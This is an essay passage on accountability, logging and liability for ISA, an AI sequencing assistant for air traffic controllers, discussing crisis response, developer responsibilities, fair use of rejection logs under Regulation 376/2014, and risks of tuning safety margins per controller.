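The director interviewed about ISA considered a hypothetical incident in which two aircraft have a close call on the runway some time after ISA enters service, and the story spreads on social media. Stroeve and colleagues report that the company would activate its crisis plan, with the safety director in charge. It would suspend the AI, resume service at lower capacity, relieve the controller and store the AI's logs.

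These are sensible first steps, but the crisis plan applies only when an incident might damage the company's reputation. A wrong suggestion that the controller caught just in time might not qualify, although its logs could be more useful than those of a widely reported incident. The company should store the logs whenever anyone reports a serious error by ISA.

Relieving a controller after a frightening event can be kind, but in the Zurich case a temporary removal lasted for years. Skyguide now takes a controller off the position until its internal investigation produces its first results. The company developing ISA could set a similar limit and say in advance that removal does not imply fault.

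The director said reporting lines for AI were clear up to the executive level, and that executives sign a statement of their accountabilities every year. However, Stroeve and colleagues found that nobody had defined what ISA's developers were responsible for, or how the company would monitor risks and learn from operations with AI. The director had promised constant monitoring, but the interviewer did not check the director's answers against documents, so the answers are better evidence of what the company intends than of what it could do.

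ISA's design and management teams accepted a recommendation to define the responsibilities of developers, maintenance engineers, controllers and managers. The developers' responsibilities should specify who tells the tower about a known error and how quickly, who tests a retrained model, and who can order a suspension. Otherwise, a developer who found that ISA's landing times were wrong in strong winds might assume that the tower already knew.

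### Logs of rejected suggestions

ISA's log of sequence changes could show where the software is weak. If controllers reject most suggestions in a north wind, engineers should check the landing-time model for that wind. But a prosecutor or manager could also use the log to build a case against one controller.

The earlier invented figures show how misleading a count of rejections could be. At 30 suggestions an hour and 290 hours a year at the runway position, each controller would see 8,700 suggestions a year. If 2% were bad, and the controller rejected 70% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, the log would contain about 550 rejections a year, about 430 of them of good suggestions. After an accident, a lawyer could use that count to make an ordinary controller look like someone who habitually ignored the assistant.

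A log might record an unanswered change as accepted even though the controller never saw it. A court could then take the entry as proof that the controller decided to trust ISA.

Regulation 376/2014 doesn't settle who may use these logs. It protects reports and information derived from them, but it doesn't mention automatic software logs. A controller's report of a rejected suggestion would therefore be protected, but the software's log of the same event might not be.

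Deleting the logs would be a mistake, because they can also clear a controller of blame. They might show that ISA's data was 15 seconds old, or that only eight seconds were left when the suggestion appeared. Developers also have a reason to keep good records, because under the new product liability rules a court can order a developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses.

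A fairer log would record what was on the screen, how old the data was, how much time remained and when the aircraft landed. It would label an unanswered change as unanswered. For routine learning, engineers could use logs that don't name the controller. The regulation already requires employers to consult staff representatives before adopting internal just culture rules, and those rules should cover access to the logs. But internal rules can't stop a criminal court from demanding the logs, and employers should tell controllers this.

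### An assistant tuned to one controller

Stroeve and colleagues warn that adapting ISA to each controller's way of working could increase the liability of both the controller and the organisation. If a controller had tuned ISA to leave smaller margins and an accident followed, a court might take that choice into account, even if the controller had passed regular competency checks.

Suppose that the difference between predicted and actual landing times is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 8 seconds. About 3% of arrivals would come early enough to use up a 15-second margin, compared with about 27% for a 5-second margin. A controller who chose the smaller margin on a quiet afternoon can't cite time pressure as an excuse, as they could if they had misjudged a gap in a busy minute.

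The employer would find it hard to blame the controller alone, since it allowed the setting. It could reduce the risk for both by testing a range of margins, approving only those that proved safe and recording who chose each one. If ISA reduced the margin on its own after learning a controller's habits, the controller might not know. The developer and the employer would then bear more responsibility than the controller.
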